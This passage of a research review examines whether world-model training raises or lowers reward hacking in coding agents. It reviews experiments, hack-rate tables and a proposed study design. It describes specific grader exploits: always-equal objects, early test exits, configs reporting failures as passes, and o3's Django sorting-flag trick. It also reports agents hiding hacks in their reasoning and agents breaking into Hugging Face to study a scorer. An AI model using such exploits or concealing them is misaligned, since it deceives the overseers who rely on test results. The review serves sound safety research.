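Even if measured exploitation fell after world-model training, better prediction might not be the cause. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether better prediction causes gains in task success. They repeated the embedding-based method on the household tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, then deliberately corrupted the training signal.

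In one version, the model earned reward for matching a real observation from a different moment in the data, so it learned false predictions. In another, a coin flip decided the reward. The prompts, base model and number of training steps stayed the same.

| Training signal | Predictions correct | Success on one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
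| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at prediction than before, but it kept about 89% of the gain in single-attempt success. The model trained with the coin flip kept about 73%. These figures come from prompts that list the available actions. Without the list, the model trained on true observations completed only 9.0% of tasks, while the other two completed over 14%.

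The training seems to have changed how the model reasons before it acts. All the trained models considered alternative actions more often and spent fewer steps in repeated cycles, which took up 24.7% of the untrained model's steps but only 2% to 3% after any of the three kinds of training. At 710 fixed points in the tasks, the models trained on true observations and those trained on mismatched ones made very different predictions about what would happen next, but chose similar actions after reasoning in writing.

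*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* had reported a control with the opposite result. With the same data and a reward only for correctly formatted output, success on household tasks rose from 13.0% to just 15.1%, and the paper concluded that the rest of its method's gain came from learning about the environment. The two results may be compatible. Once nearly every response has the right format, all the responses in a group earn the same reward, and GRPO has nothing left to reinforce. Coin-flip rewards still differ within a group, so the weights keep changing. If this is right, the format control changed the model too little to serve as a placebo.

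Other work does find a benefit from prediction itself. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) trained a small model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Agents that wrote a plan before acting solved 25.6% of puzzles on the first attempt, and agents that also predicted the next state solved 36.3%. Che and colleagues cite a controlled study of Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning. Neither result rules out the kind of placebo effect that Che and colleagues found, but both suggest that accurate prediction matters more when success depends on tracking an exact state. In this respect, programming is closer to these puzzles than to household tasks.

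The audit is limited to models of about 7 billion parameters and doesn't include execution traces. Its error margins account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs. In its other text environment, a set of science tasks, every version of the model succeeded on less than 2% of attempts, which left little basis for comparing them.

A model that considers more alternatives could hack less because it finds an honest solution where it used to give up, or hack more because it notices a loophole it used to miss. Either change could happen even if its knowledge of consequences played no part. A study of exploitation therefore needs a comparison group trained on false predictions.

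### The nearest existing experiment

Shrivastava and colleagues come closest to the right design. They trained two copies of each of three starting models for 500 steps, one with the loss on the terminal's replies and one without. Both copies had the same tasks, number of attempts and reward. To check that the added loss worked, they measured how well each model predicted the terminal's replies to a different, stronger agent. For the largest model, training with the added loss cut the average prediction loss from 0.24 to 0.07 on one set of tasks, while ordinary reinforcement learning hardly changed it.

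Their main results are pass rates, which count an exploit as a success if it passes the tests. Anyone with the saved attempts could search both halves of each pair for exploits, which would be the easiest way to get a first measurement. This might not reveal much, because the researchers didn't design the tests to be exploitable. If neither model found a loophole, the comparison wouldn't show which one would have used it.

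Meta ran propensity tests on its Code World Model, but tests of one finished model can't show how it would have behaved without world-model training.

### Designing a matched comparison

A valid test would start from one base model and give copies of it different material before reinforcement learning. The copies then form the arms of the experiment:

| Arm | Extra training material | What a difference from the trace arm would show |
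|---|---|---|
| Traces | Programs with their true execution traces | |
| Programs only | The same programs, without traces | The effect of learning what code does, beyond reading more code |
| Neither | None | The effect of the whole package |
| Shuffled traces | The same programs, with traces from other programs | The effect of correct predictions, beyond that of practising prediction |

Traces are long, so the programs-only arm would need more passes over the code, or more code of the same kind, to use as much computation. The shuffled arm is based on the mismatched observations used by Che and colleagues. Unlike those observations, false traces might damage the model's coding, so researchers would also have to measure how well it solves tasks honestly.

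Every arm would then go through identical reinforcement learning with a flawed grader. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) offers a template. It trains models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 programming-contest problems, using rewards from a leaky evaluator that accepts some illegitimate solutions. A strict evaluator checks the same submissions, but its results are not used in training. The difference between the two pass rates estimates the share of submissions that pass only because of the leak. This estimate misses cases where an agent cheats but still gets the right answer, like the o3 run that copied correct identifiers from an answer file, so someone would still have to inspect a sample of the attempts. Some models in that study first train on synthetic documents about the test environment, and the traces would be added at that stage.

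An "identical" comparison also has to match the difficulty of the tasks. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that an easier dataset slowed and reduced reward hacking. The researchers doubled the training from 400 steps to 800 to test whether the models just needed longer to learn the exploit, but the hack rates hardly changed. These results also modestly support the idea that agents cheat less when they can find honest solutions.

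*SimHack*, which draws on 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems, reports that moving from easy tasks to hard ones makes hacking worse and that more attempts per task make it start sooner. Chance also affects when hacking rises sharply, so the study needs several seeds (repeated runs that differ only in their random choices).

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows why the final measurement must come after reinforcement learning. It tests character training, which is meant to give a model particular rules or values, by putting the trained models through reinforcement learning in exploitable coding environments. It compares their hack rates before and after reinforcement learning, over repeated training runs, and reports their performance on ordinary tasks separately. Character training didn't prevent reward hacking. The same procedure would work with traces in place of character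 training.

That study uses held-out tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, whose tests contradict the task description, so any pass is a cheat and scoring is simple. But because these tasks have no honest solution ($p$ is always zero in the toy model above), the study can't test whether world-model training reduces cheating by making honest solutions easier to find. Besides impossible tasks, which show what an agent does when honest work can't succeed, a study would need solvable tasks with a flawed grader to measure how often the agent exploits the grader anyway.

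### Comparing models of equal ability

The comparison also needs the equally capable model described earlier. Researchers could produce it by giving the programs-only arm more coding practice until it solves as many tasks as the trace arm under a strict grader, before starting reinforcement learning. Any remaining difference in hack rate would be the differential effect, which is the safety improvement beyond what the added capability alone would have brought.

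Matching the arms on honest ability after reinforcement learning would be easier but less reliable. A model that discovers an exploit early may stop improving at honest work, because the exploit already earns full reward. Checkpoints with equal honest ability would then come from different points in training, so one arm would have had more time to learn the exploit.

The comparison at equal computation is still worth reporting because a developer with a fixed budget can use it to predict the effect of using traces, whatever the reason for that effect. A safety researcher can use the comparison at equal ability to see whether traces reduce hacking more than other ways of making a model more capable. Suppose the trace arm hacks on 15% of attempts, and the programs-only arm hacks on 20% at equal computation but 15% at equal ability. Traces would have reduced hacking, but only as much as other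 coding practice that brought the model to the same ability.

### How large the study would have to be

Distinguishing a hack rate of 20% from one of 15% takes about 900 independent attempts in each arm. This assumes the usual standards: a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.85\right]}{(0.20 - 0.15)^2} \approx 900.$$

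Attempts at the same task aren't independent, because an obvious loophole makes exploitation more likely on every attempt. If each task gets nine attempts and the correlation between them is 0.3 (an invented but plausible figure), the number of attempts needed grows by a factor of $1 + 8 \times 0.3 = 3.4$, to about 3,100. Comparing the arms task by task would reduce that number somewhat.

The variation between training runs is a harder problem, because no number of attempts from a single pair of models can remove it. If one run discovers an exploit that another misses, their hack rates may differ widely even within the same arm. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the hack rate between runs and $\Delta$ the difference to detect. The number of runs needed in each arm is roughly

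$$2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

If $\sigma$ and the difference to be detected are both 5 percentage points, each arm needs about 16 runs. If $\sigma$ were 10 points, detecting the same difference would take about 63 runs per arm. At that higher $\sigma$, detecting a drop from 40% to 20% would take only about four runs per arm, or slightly more after correcting for the small sample.

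In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, one run of reinforcement learning took 28 hours on two Nvidia B200 processors for the household tasks, and five days on eight of them for customer service. At those rates, four arms of 16 runs each would take between about 3,600 and 61,000 processor-hours, not counting the training on traces or the extra runs at equal ability. With four runs per arm, the range would be about 900 to 15,000.

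## Do more capable and better-informed models exploit less?

Without a matched comparison, the best available evidence comes from experiments that test parts of the argument. Researchers have compared hack rates across models of different ability, changed the reward for honest work, and taught models about their graders. This evidence is indirect because none of these studies varies a world-model objective, and a model that gained its ability from execution traces might behave differently from one that gained it another way.

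### Hack rates across models

Thaman tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning event logs or making a program faster, all of which have an honest solution. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven linked tasks. He also built harder versions, which need more honest work but offer the same exploits.

| Model | Tasks solved | Hack rate | Hack rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
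| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
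| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

The table gives no sign that ability alone makes models honest, since the three weakest models all hacked on less than 1% of the standard tasks. The correlation between tasks solved and hack rate is about +0.26, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Without the two Claude 4.5 models, it is about +0.6. Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit, while o3, which solved almost the same share of tasks, used one in about 12% of its runs.

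The most controlled comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, which share an architecture and pre-training. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from worked examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's solve rate was 3.4 percentage points higher, but it hacked far more often (95% confidence interval 10.0–18.5%, against 0.1–2.6% for V3). The gap was similar in all four families of tasks. Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association, but not as proof that reinforcement learning is the cause, because everything after pre-training differed between the two models.

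In this pair, the more capable model also exploited more, and it had gained its extra capability through training on reward. World-model training would add capability in a different way, but developers would normally still follow it with reinforcement learning.

*ImpossibleBench* reaches a similar conclusion, that stronger models generally cheat more. On 349 software-repair tasks, GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models tested, cheated 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other and 76% of the time when a single test expected a wrong value. Anthropic's models are an exception, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, weaker Sonnet 3.7.

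A model that rarely exploits one test may still exploit another. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents tables of data and asked them to predict one column. The exploits rely on the data, not on tampering with the grader. In one task, the same entities, such as users or devices, appear in both the training data and the public test data. A legitimate pattern accounts for about 40% of the variation in the target. Another 40% comes from an offset specific to each entity, which an agent can estimate by averaging the target over that entity's training rows. Using these averages improves the public score but fails on a hidden test set with new entities.

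Across the three tasks, 57.1% of judgments were that a run had exploited such a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, although its immediate predecessor never exploited Thaman's standard tasks. Part of the contrast is due to differences in what the benchmarks count as an exploit. The basic instructions to the agents didn't rule out the lookup, and an analyst who expected the same users to return could defend it as sound practice. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.8%, but this isn't clearly a sign of honesty, because more than half of its runs logged no experiments.

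### Finding an exploit and being willing to use it

A model's hack rate depends on both whether it can find an exploit and whether it uses one it has found. *Investigating reward hacking*, a report by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, separates the two. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular comment. In a harder one, the grader computes the expected answers from the same inputs it passes to the submitted code, so the code can change those inputs to cases with known answers.

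Weaker models were poor at finding exploits. When asked to look for them, Llama models found significantly fewer than Qwen models, and Qwen3 4B missed many kinds altogether. The researchers then fine-tuned four models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits when asked to look. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen3 32B in less than 5%.

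Two models can therefore be equally good at finding exploits and differ at least fivefold in how often they use them. If world-model training made a model better at finding exploits, the effect on its behavior would depend on how often it already uses the ones it finds. The training might do little harm in a model like Qwen3 32B and considerably more in one like GPT-OSS 20B.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* found the same split among much stronger models. The researchers showed 14 unmodified models a few earlier submissions by an agent that had learned to hack, then gave them a new task. With ten examples of a hack that rewrites test reports, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Most of the smaller open models also stayed below 1%, but some of them probably couldn't recognise or reproduce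 the hack, so a low rate can reflect either restraint or a lack of ability.

GPT-5.5 also hacked more often when it could retry after failing. In a second experiment, the model received the failed test output and could revise its code over several rounds. It hacked in 24.9% of the tasks where its first attempt had failed. This fits Gui's finding that agents try honest work first and look for a shortcut when they stall.

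The study's theory of how hacks spread from agent to agent gives ability a double role. Each agent in a chain sees $k$ passing submissions from the agent before it. Let $\theta_1$ be its chance of producing a hack when exactly one of the $k$ is a hack, and $u_0$ its chance of passing when none is. While hacks are rare, their share of passing submissions grows at each step by the factor

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

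With $k = 5$ and $u_0 = 0.5$, hacks spread if $\theta_1$ is above 0.1 and die out if it is below. Greater ability raises $u_0$, which dilutes the hacks with honest solutions, but it can also raise $\theta_1$, because a more capable agent is better at making the hack work.

Execution prediction could help a model devise other exploits besides the always-equal object described earlier. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, a test for the Django web framework required two objects to be unequal at first and equal later. The test sorted the objects in between, and OpenAI's o3 exploited this. It changed the sorting operation to set a hidden flag, and the equality check to give a different answer once the flag was set. Devising this exploit requires working out the order in which the test's lines run and what each object holds at each point.

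### When honest work pays

If the argument from competence is right, agents should exploit less when honest work earns enough reward. Wu and Tang (2026) test this most directly in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested it.

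Both models went through the same phases in each of five repeated runs. For about the first 10 steps, they often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own solutions failed the new tests. They then tried honest solutions until about step 25, but they could solve few of the problems, so they went back to rewriting the tests. This time they replaced the checks with print statements that couldn't fail. At the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%.

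Two further experiments suggest that the models returned to hacking because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. In the first, which used easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but the weaker Llama model did. In the second, Wu and Tang capped the number of correct solutions that could influence each update, at between 50 and 10 of the 256 attempts. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This is the best evidence for the argument from competence, because the cap reduces the reward for honest work without changing the problems or the available exploit.

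The same experiments show why ability has no fixed effect on hacking. Phi-4-mini was the stronger programmer, solving 15.2% of the test problems when trained without access to the tests, compared with 6.8% for Llama. It ended up hacking more than Llama on the harder training set, but on the easier set only Phi-4-mini stayed honest. Greater ability seems to help only when it lets the model solve enough of the training tasks. StepCodeReasoner's 1.4-point gain in writing code is probably too small to do that, though no one has tested it in this setting.

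Wu and Tang also suggest that the honest phase taught the models what passing code looks like, which made their later hacks more effective. This is their interpretation, and they didn't isolate the effect. If they are right, some of what a model learns from honest work is also useful for hacking.

Results on Thaman's harder tasks support the link between difficulty and exploitation in larger models. Honest solutions to these tasks took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models had higher hack rates. The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are not individually significant, but it is unlikely that all 13 rates rose by chance. Later training mattered more than difficulty in this comparison, since the DeepSeek siblings differed by 13.3 points on the same standard tasks, while the largest increase on the harder tasks was 8.4 points.

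Hack rates in the chained tasks jumped when a chain reached its fifth task. Thaman points out that this is the first task whose result the agent can't check, because the grader uses hidden data or a hidden memory limit. He thinks shortcuts become more attractive once an agent can't verify its own work. Better prediction could help by letting an agent estimate how its program would behave without running it, but it can't reveal hidden data. A longer chain may also raise hack rates by offering more chances to cheat.

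Prasad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the amount of data. The hack rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, probably because an honest pattern is easier to learn from more data. The rate didn't fall in the entity task, where the lookup remained the easiest way to get a high score. Being able to earn more reward honestly may not stop a model from using an exploit that still earns more reward.

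One result in *ImpossibleBench* seems to contradict all this, since models cheated more on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier. This is probably because the impossible versions have no honest solution, so an easier task can't help an honest attempt succeed. It can still make the exploit easier, because the agent needs less time to understand the code it will tamper with.

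### Do exploiting agents know what they are doing?

World-model training could also reduce exploitation by curing ignorance, if agents exploit graders because they don't foresee the results. Prasad and colleagues examined what agents wrote in the 681 runs that both of their judges labelled as reward hacking. A third language model sorted these runs by the awareness they showed:

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
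|---|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
| Discussed only overfitting or generalisation | 225 | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness | 46 | 6.8% |
| Left no usable text | 6 | 0.9% |

In 404 runs (59.3%), the agent either identified the shortcut or questioned the method. In 92.4%, it showed some awareness. The 92.4% figure is weak evidence, because a general remark about overfitting doesn't show that the agent knew what was wrong with its own solution.

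The 59.3% figure may overstate how often agents suspected their method was invalid. An agent that reports good results from averaging each entity's rows has noticed the structure of the data, but it may not have foreseen that the method would fail on new entities. Only the 113 runs in the second row show clear doubt about validity, so on the strictest reading, the agent suspected its method was invalid and submitted the result anyway in about one in six exploiting runs.

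A second experiment is more informative because it supplied the missing knowledge. In half of all runs, the prompt warned that a better score doesn't count as success if it depends on leakage, duplicated data, entity overlap or similar shortcuts, and told agents to discard any such solution. The hack rate fell by only 6.2 points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the change came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, which could be chance.

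The warning did change what agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues matched runs on the same data with and without the warning. Among 238 pairs where the agent hacked both times, the share that explicitly recognised the method as invalid was 9.7% without the warning and 26.5% with it. These agents had the relevant information and still submitted the exploit. Asking agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid didn't help either. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the hack rate was 56.3% with the labels and 55.6% without.

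Other studies also found exploits by models with accurate knowledge. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale. One model correctly predicted that changing the number of iterations would make the grader report a larger speed-up without making the code much faster, and it used that prediction to choose the exploit.

In the transmission study, researchers questioned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after reinforcement learning had taught it to hack, under a system prompt that called hacking misaligned. On a multiple-choice question, the model still identified ending the test process early as a reward hack. But when asked about the same step in its own solution, it tended to say the step was meant to prevent reward hacking. The model still knew what a reward hack was but didn't apply that knowledge to its own behavior. In other models in the study,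 the written reasoning concealed nearly every hack, so analyses of what agents write may underestimate what they know.

*ImpossibleBench* shows that a model's behavior can change greatly while its knowledge stays the same. On programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of tasks under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict prompt that told it to stop and report flawed tests. The strict prompt taught GPT-5 nothing about how code runs, so the model must already have been able to detect the contradictions.

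Ignorance may still explain some exploitation, particularly in runs where the agent called the shortcut a success, but it doesn't look like the main cause in these experiments. If it isn't, a better understanding of consequences wouldn't remove most exploitation unless training also gave the agent a reason to act on that understanding.

### Knowledge of the grader

World-model training might even increase reward hacking if it teaches a model how its grader works. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model can learn during reinforcement learning to use its earlier knowledge of a testing environment for reward hacking. The transmission study builds on their method with four open models.

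Its researchers first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write about 49,000 documents from a fictional world. The documents conveyed seven facts, all of them about reward hacking as undesirable behaviour. Three of the facts described specific tricks:

- returning an object that counts as equal to everything;
- ending the test process before any test can fail;
- adding a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed.

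The researchers trained the four models on these documents, which described the tricks only as things a well-behaved model avoids, and then on 50,000 ordinary conversations with references to hacking removed. Next, they ran reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, using a grader that could be exploited and a prompt that didn't mention hacking. All four models learned to hack, although Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so later and less often.

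For two of the models, the researchers also made one version without the documents and another without the reinforcement learning. Both versions rarely passed even the leaky grader, so they can't have hacked successfully very often. The documents and the reinforcement learning both seem to have been necessary for frequent successful hacking. This is the closest thing to a comparison between informed and uninformed agents, and the informed ones exploited more.

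The result only partly carries over to world-model training. The documents spelled out the exploits, whereas a model trained to predict terminal output has to learn them from examples. The programming problems were also so hard that honest solutions rarely earned reward, the same condition under which Wu and Tang's models returned to hacking. With easier problems, the same knowledge might have had less effect.

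Evidence from the most advanced systems is less controlled. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident suggests that capable agents may look for information about the grader if training hasn't supplied it, but a single case can't show whether better prediction makes such behaviour more likely. In June 2026, METR had also said that its estimate of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete was not robust. Undetected exploits can distort such estimates.

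Training data can also directly teach a model to hack. *Countdown-Code* uses a small environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or manipulate the test code. When developers fine-tune a model on another model's solutions, some of those solutions may be hacks. In this environment, the model learned to hack even when only 1% of the solutions were hacks. Reinforcement learning then brought the hacking back, amplified it and spread it to other kinds of task.

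Recordings of agents at work, which serve as data for state prediction, may carry a similar risk. This is an inference, and none of these studies tests it. The prediction loss doesn't depend on whether an action was good, so a developer has no need to remove failed or dishonest attempts. The danger probably depends on which parts of a recording the model learns to produce:

- If it trains on the commands as well as the replies, it practises any exploits in the data, much as the models in *Countdown-Code* did.
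- If it trains only on the replies, it learns that deleting a failing test leads to a clean report, but it doesn't practise deleting tests. This is closer to the experiment with documents, where the knowledge led to hacking only after reinforcement learning.

Keeping only successful attempts wouldn't solve the problem, because a successful exploit also passes the tests. Suppose 100 recordings contain 30 honest solutions, 2 exploits and 68 failures. Keeping only the 32 attempts that passed would raise the share of exploits from 2% to about 6%. To remove the exploits, a developer would have to search for them or check each attempt with a stricter grader.

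Execution traces of ordinary functions should carry much less of this risk. A trace of `double_until` shows how a loop runs and contains no tests, rewards or test reports. Training on such traces could still improve a model's general ability to work out an exploit, but it wouldn't give the model an example of one.

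## How much does world-model training raise coding and agent ability?

World-model training makes models much better at predicting what programs do. It also seems to make them better at writing programs and working as agents, but those gains are smaller and depend on what the model learns to predict. Training that improves only prediction adds little dangerous ability, but it also does little to help agents solve more tasks without cheating, which was one of the main ways it might have reduced reward hacking.

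### Meta's Code World Model

Meta released its Code World Model in September 2025 as an open-weights model for research. It has 32 billion parameters and went through four stages of training: 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, 5 trillion tokens of mid-training, 100 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, and 172 billion tokens of reinforcement learning on software repair, programming contests and mathematics. World-model data made up 30% of the mid-training mix, or about 1.5 trillion tokens. Another 40% was general code, and the last 30% repeated material from the first stage to preserve what the model had learned there.

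*CWM* describes two main kinds of world-model data. The first is execution traces. Meta collected more than 120 million Python functions, generated inputs for them, and recorded the local variables around each line that ran, like the trace of `double_until` above. It added traces of contest solutions and of the test suites in more than 21,000 runnable copies of software repositories. Meta also used another language model to rewrite 75 million of the function traces in plain English, which it hoped would transfer more easily to ordinary reasoning.

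The second kind is 3 million recordings of agents, built on existing Llama and Qwen models, trying to fix bugs in about 3,150 repositories. In 55% of the recordings, the bug came from the project's real history. In the rest, Meta had introduced it, for example by swapping two variables or deleting a return statement. Meta kept the failed attempts along with the successful ones because it wanted the model to learn how the environment responds.

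The model learned to produce the agent's commands as well as the environment's replies, and Meta left a random half of the replies out of the loss because they varied so little. Training on these recordings therefore combines state prediction with imitation of other agents, and any gain could come from either. Because the model learns to produce the agent's commands, it would also practise any exploits in the recordings.

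Meta reports that its model solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix so that hidden tests pass. The model also predicted 94.3% of function outputs correctly on CRUXEval. Neither score measures how much the world-model data contributed.

To reach the 65.8% score, the model wrote 16 candidate fixes and 40 new tests for each issue, and a selection procedure chose the candidate that did best on the existing tests and then on the new ones. The model solved 53.9% of issues with a single attempt. When Meta replaced its own agent software with two public alternatives, the score fell to between 36.0% and 42.6%.

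Much of the 53.9% score depended on reinforcement learning. Meta trained early versions of the model on software repair, selected their best attempts, and added these to the fine-tuning data for the next version. Without such examples, the fine-tuned model solved hardly any issues because it made formatting errors. Successive rounds raised its score to 30%, 37% and 43% before the final reinforcement learning stage.

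The CRUXEval score has a similar history:

| How the model answers | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the output directly | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Writes out the full execution trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasons in ordinary language | 83.3% | 94.3% |

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the model's accuracy when it wrote out traces, the skill that the trace data teaches directly. The 94.3% comes from ordinary reasoning, which improved by 11 points. Traces do have the advantage of being shorter, averaging 497 tokens compared with 1,164 for reasoning.

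SWE-bench Verified has also lost credibility since Meta used it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. These faulty problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026. Faulty tests distort absolute scores more than comparisons between two versions of one model, because both versions are scored on the same tests.

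### What the world-model data added

Meta did make such a comparison, with smaller models. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, then continued training on different data mixes for another 1 trillion. It added three datasets one after another, starting with records of code changes from GitHub pull requests. It then fine-tuned each version but did no reinforcement learning.

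| Mid-training data | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three datasets | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent recordings | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Traces improved the model's predictions about code the most, raising output prediction by 29.3 points and input prediction by 5.7, but they were the only dataset that didn't improve software repair. Agent recordings barely changed output prediction but raised the SWE-bench score by 3.7 points, about as much as the pull requests had.

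These differences have wide error margins. If each score comes from one attempt at each of the 500 problems, the difference between two scores near 20% has a margin of about 5 points either way. Comparing the models problem by problem would narrow this margin, but variation between training runs would widen it. Traces could therefore have helped or harmed software repair by a few points, and the gain from agent recordings could be partly chance.

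Meta didn't test traces without pull requests or agent recordings without traces, so the gain from each dataset may depend on the ones added before it. It also didn't train a version on the replies alone, which a test of state prediction would need.

Traces and recordings together added 3.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. Nobody has published the same comparison for the 32-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. The effect might be larger, since Meta expects world-model data to give reinforcement learning a better starting point. It might also be smaller if reinforcement learning teaches the same skills anyway, as it largely did when tool-using models learned to recognise requests that no tool could meet.

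### From predicting programs to writing them

*ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026, Association for Computational Linguistics), a second study, was designed to turn skill at prediction into skill at writing code. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to predict how code executes, then used reinforcement learning to train it to write programs that pass unit tests.

For the first stage, a language model wrote short Python programs that had to use particular data types, methods and nested loops or conditions. The researchers kept only the programs whose output the base model predicted correctly at most three times in ten. They trained the 7B model to imitate 30,000 worked predictions from a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning on another 30,000 examples. The model had to predict each program's output and answer up to ten questions about the intermediate steps.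 For `double_until(3, 10)`, it might have to say which line runs after `n = n * 2`, or what value and type `n` has at that point.

The reward combines the two parts:

$$R = 2\left[(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{output}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{steps}}\right]$$

Here $R_{\text{output}}$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{steps}}$ is the share of step questions answered correctly, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A response with six of ten steps correct gets a reward of 1.6 if its output is right and 0.6 if its output is wrong.

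Tang and colleagues then gave several versions of the model the same reinforcement learning on unit tests. The prediction scores below are from before this stage, and the code-writing scores are from after it. Each score is an average over several benchmarks.

| First stage | Predicting execution | Writing code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 53.9% |
| Reward for predicting outputs and inputs | 71.4% | 54.6% |
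| Imitation, then the same reward | 76.3% | 54.9% |
| Imitation, then reward for steps as well | 80.8% | 57.1% |

The full method improved prediction by 20.0 points and code writing by 3.2. The code-writing gain is measured against ordinary reinforcement learning on unit tests. Measuring from the untrained base model would overstate the method's effect, because ordinary training alone raised the score from 51.0% to 53.9%. The paper's claimed improvement of up to 5.9 points over ordinary training doesn't match the gain on any individual benchmark. It appears to be the relative rise in the average, since 3.2 is 5.9% of 53.9.

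Even the 3.2 points may overstate the effect of learning to predict, because the model with no first stage had less training overall and never imitated the stronger model. A fairer baseline would have used the same amount of computation for more practice at writing code. The models in the last two rows both went through the imitation stage and differed mainly in the reward for steps, which added 2.2 points. The paper doesn't give error margins for these scores.

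The gains were also uneven. Compared with unit-test training alone, the full method added 10.1 points on the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, 4.9 on the medium ones and 1.8 on the hard ones. On the full BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely heavily on software libraries, it added only 0.1 points. The model's accuracy at predicting what library code does rose from 56.0% to 64.7%, but this didn't make it better at writing such code.

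World-model training clearly improves execution prediction, but its effect on writing code is less clear. In StepCodeReasoner, as in the previous study, a large change in prediction came with a small change in programming. This comparison is rough, because a point on one benchmark may be harder to gain than a point on another.

One likely reason is that writing a program requires understanding the request and choosing an algorithm, skills that tracing a finished program doesn't teach. Coding agents can also run their code and read the result, so they have less need to predict it. Prediction should help more when running the code is slow, expensive or dangerous, but neither benchmark tests that.

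### Skills that didn't transfer

Even on prediction tasks, models mostly learned what the training rewarded. When Tang and colleagues rewarded only answers about variables, the model identified the execution path 54.6% of the time, against 73.0% when they also rewarded answers about the next line. Rewarding answers about intermediate steps made no difference on average across three tests that ask only for a program's output or input, because it improved output prediction by 1 to 2 points but lowered input prediction from 84.3% to 81.0%. Almost all of the gains were on tests of intermediate steps, which resemble the training questions.

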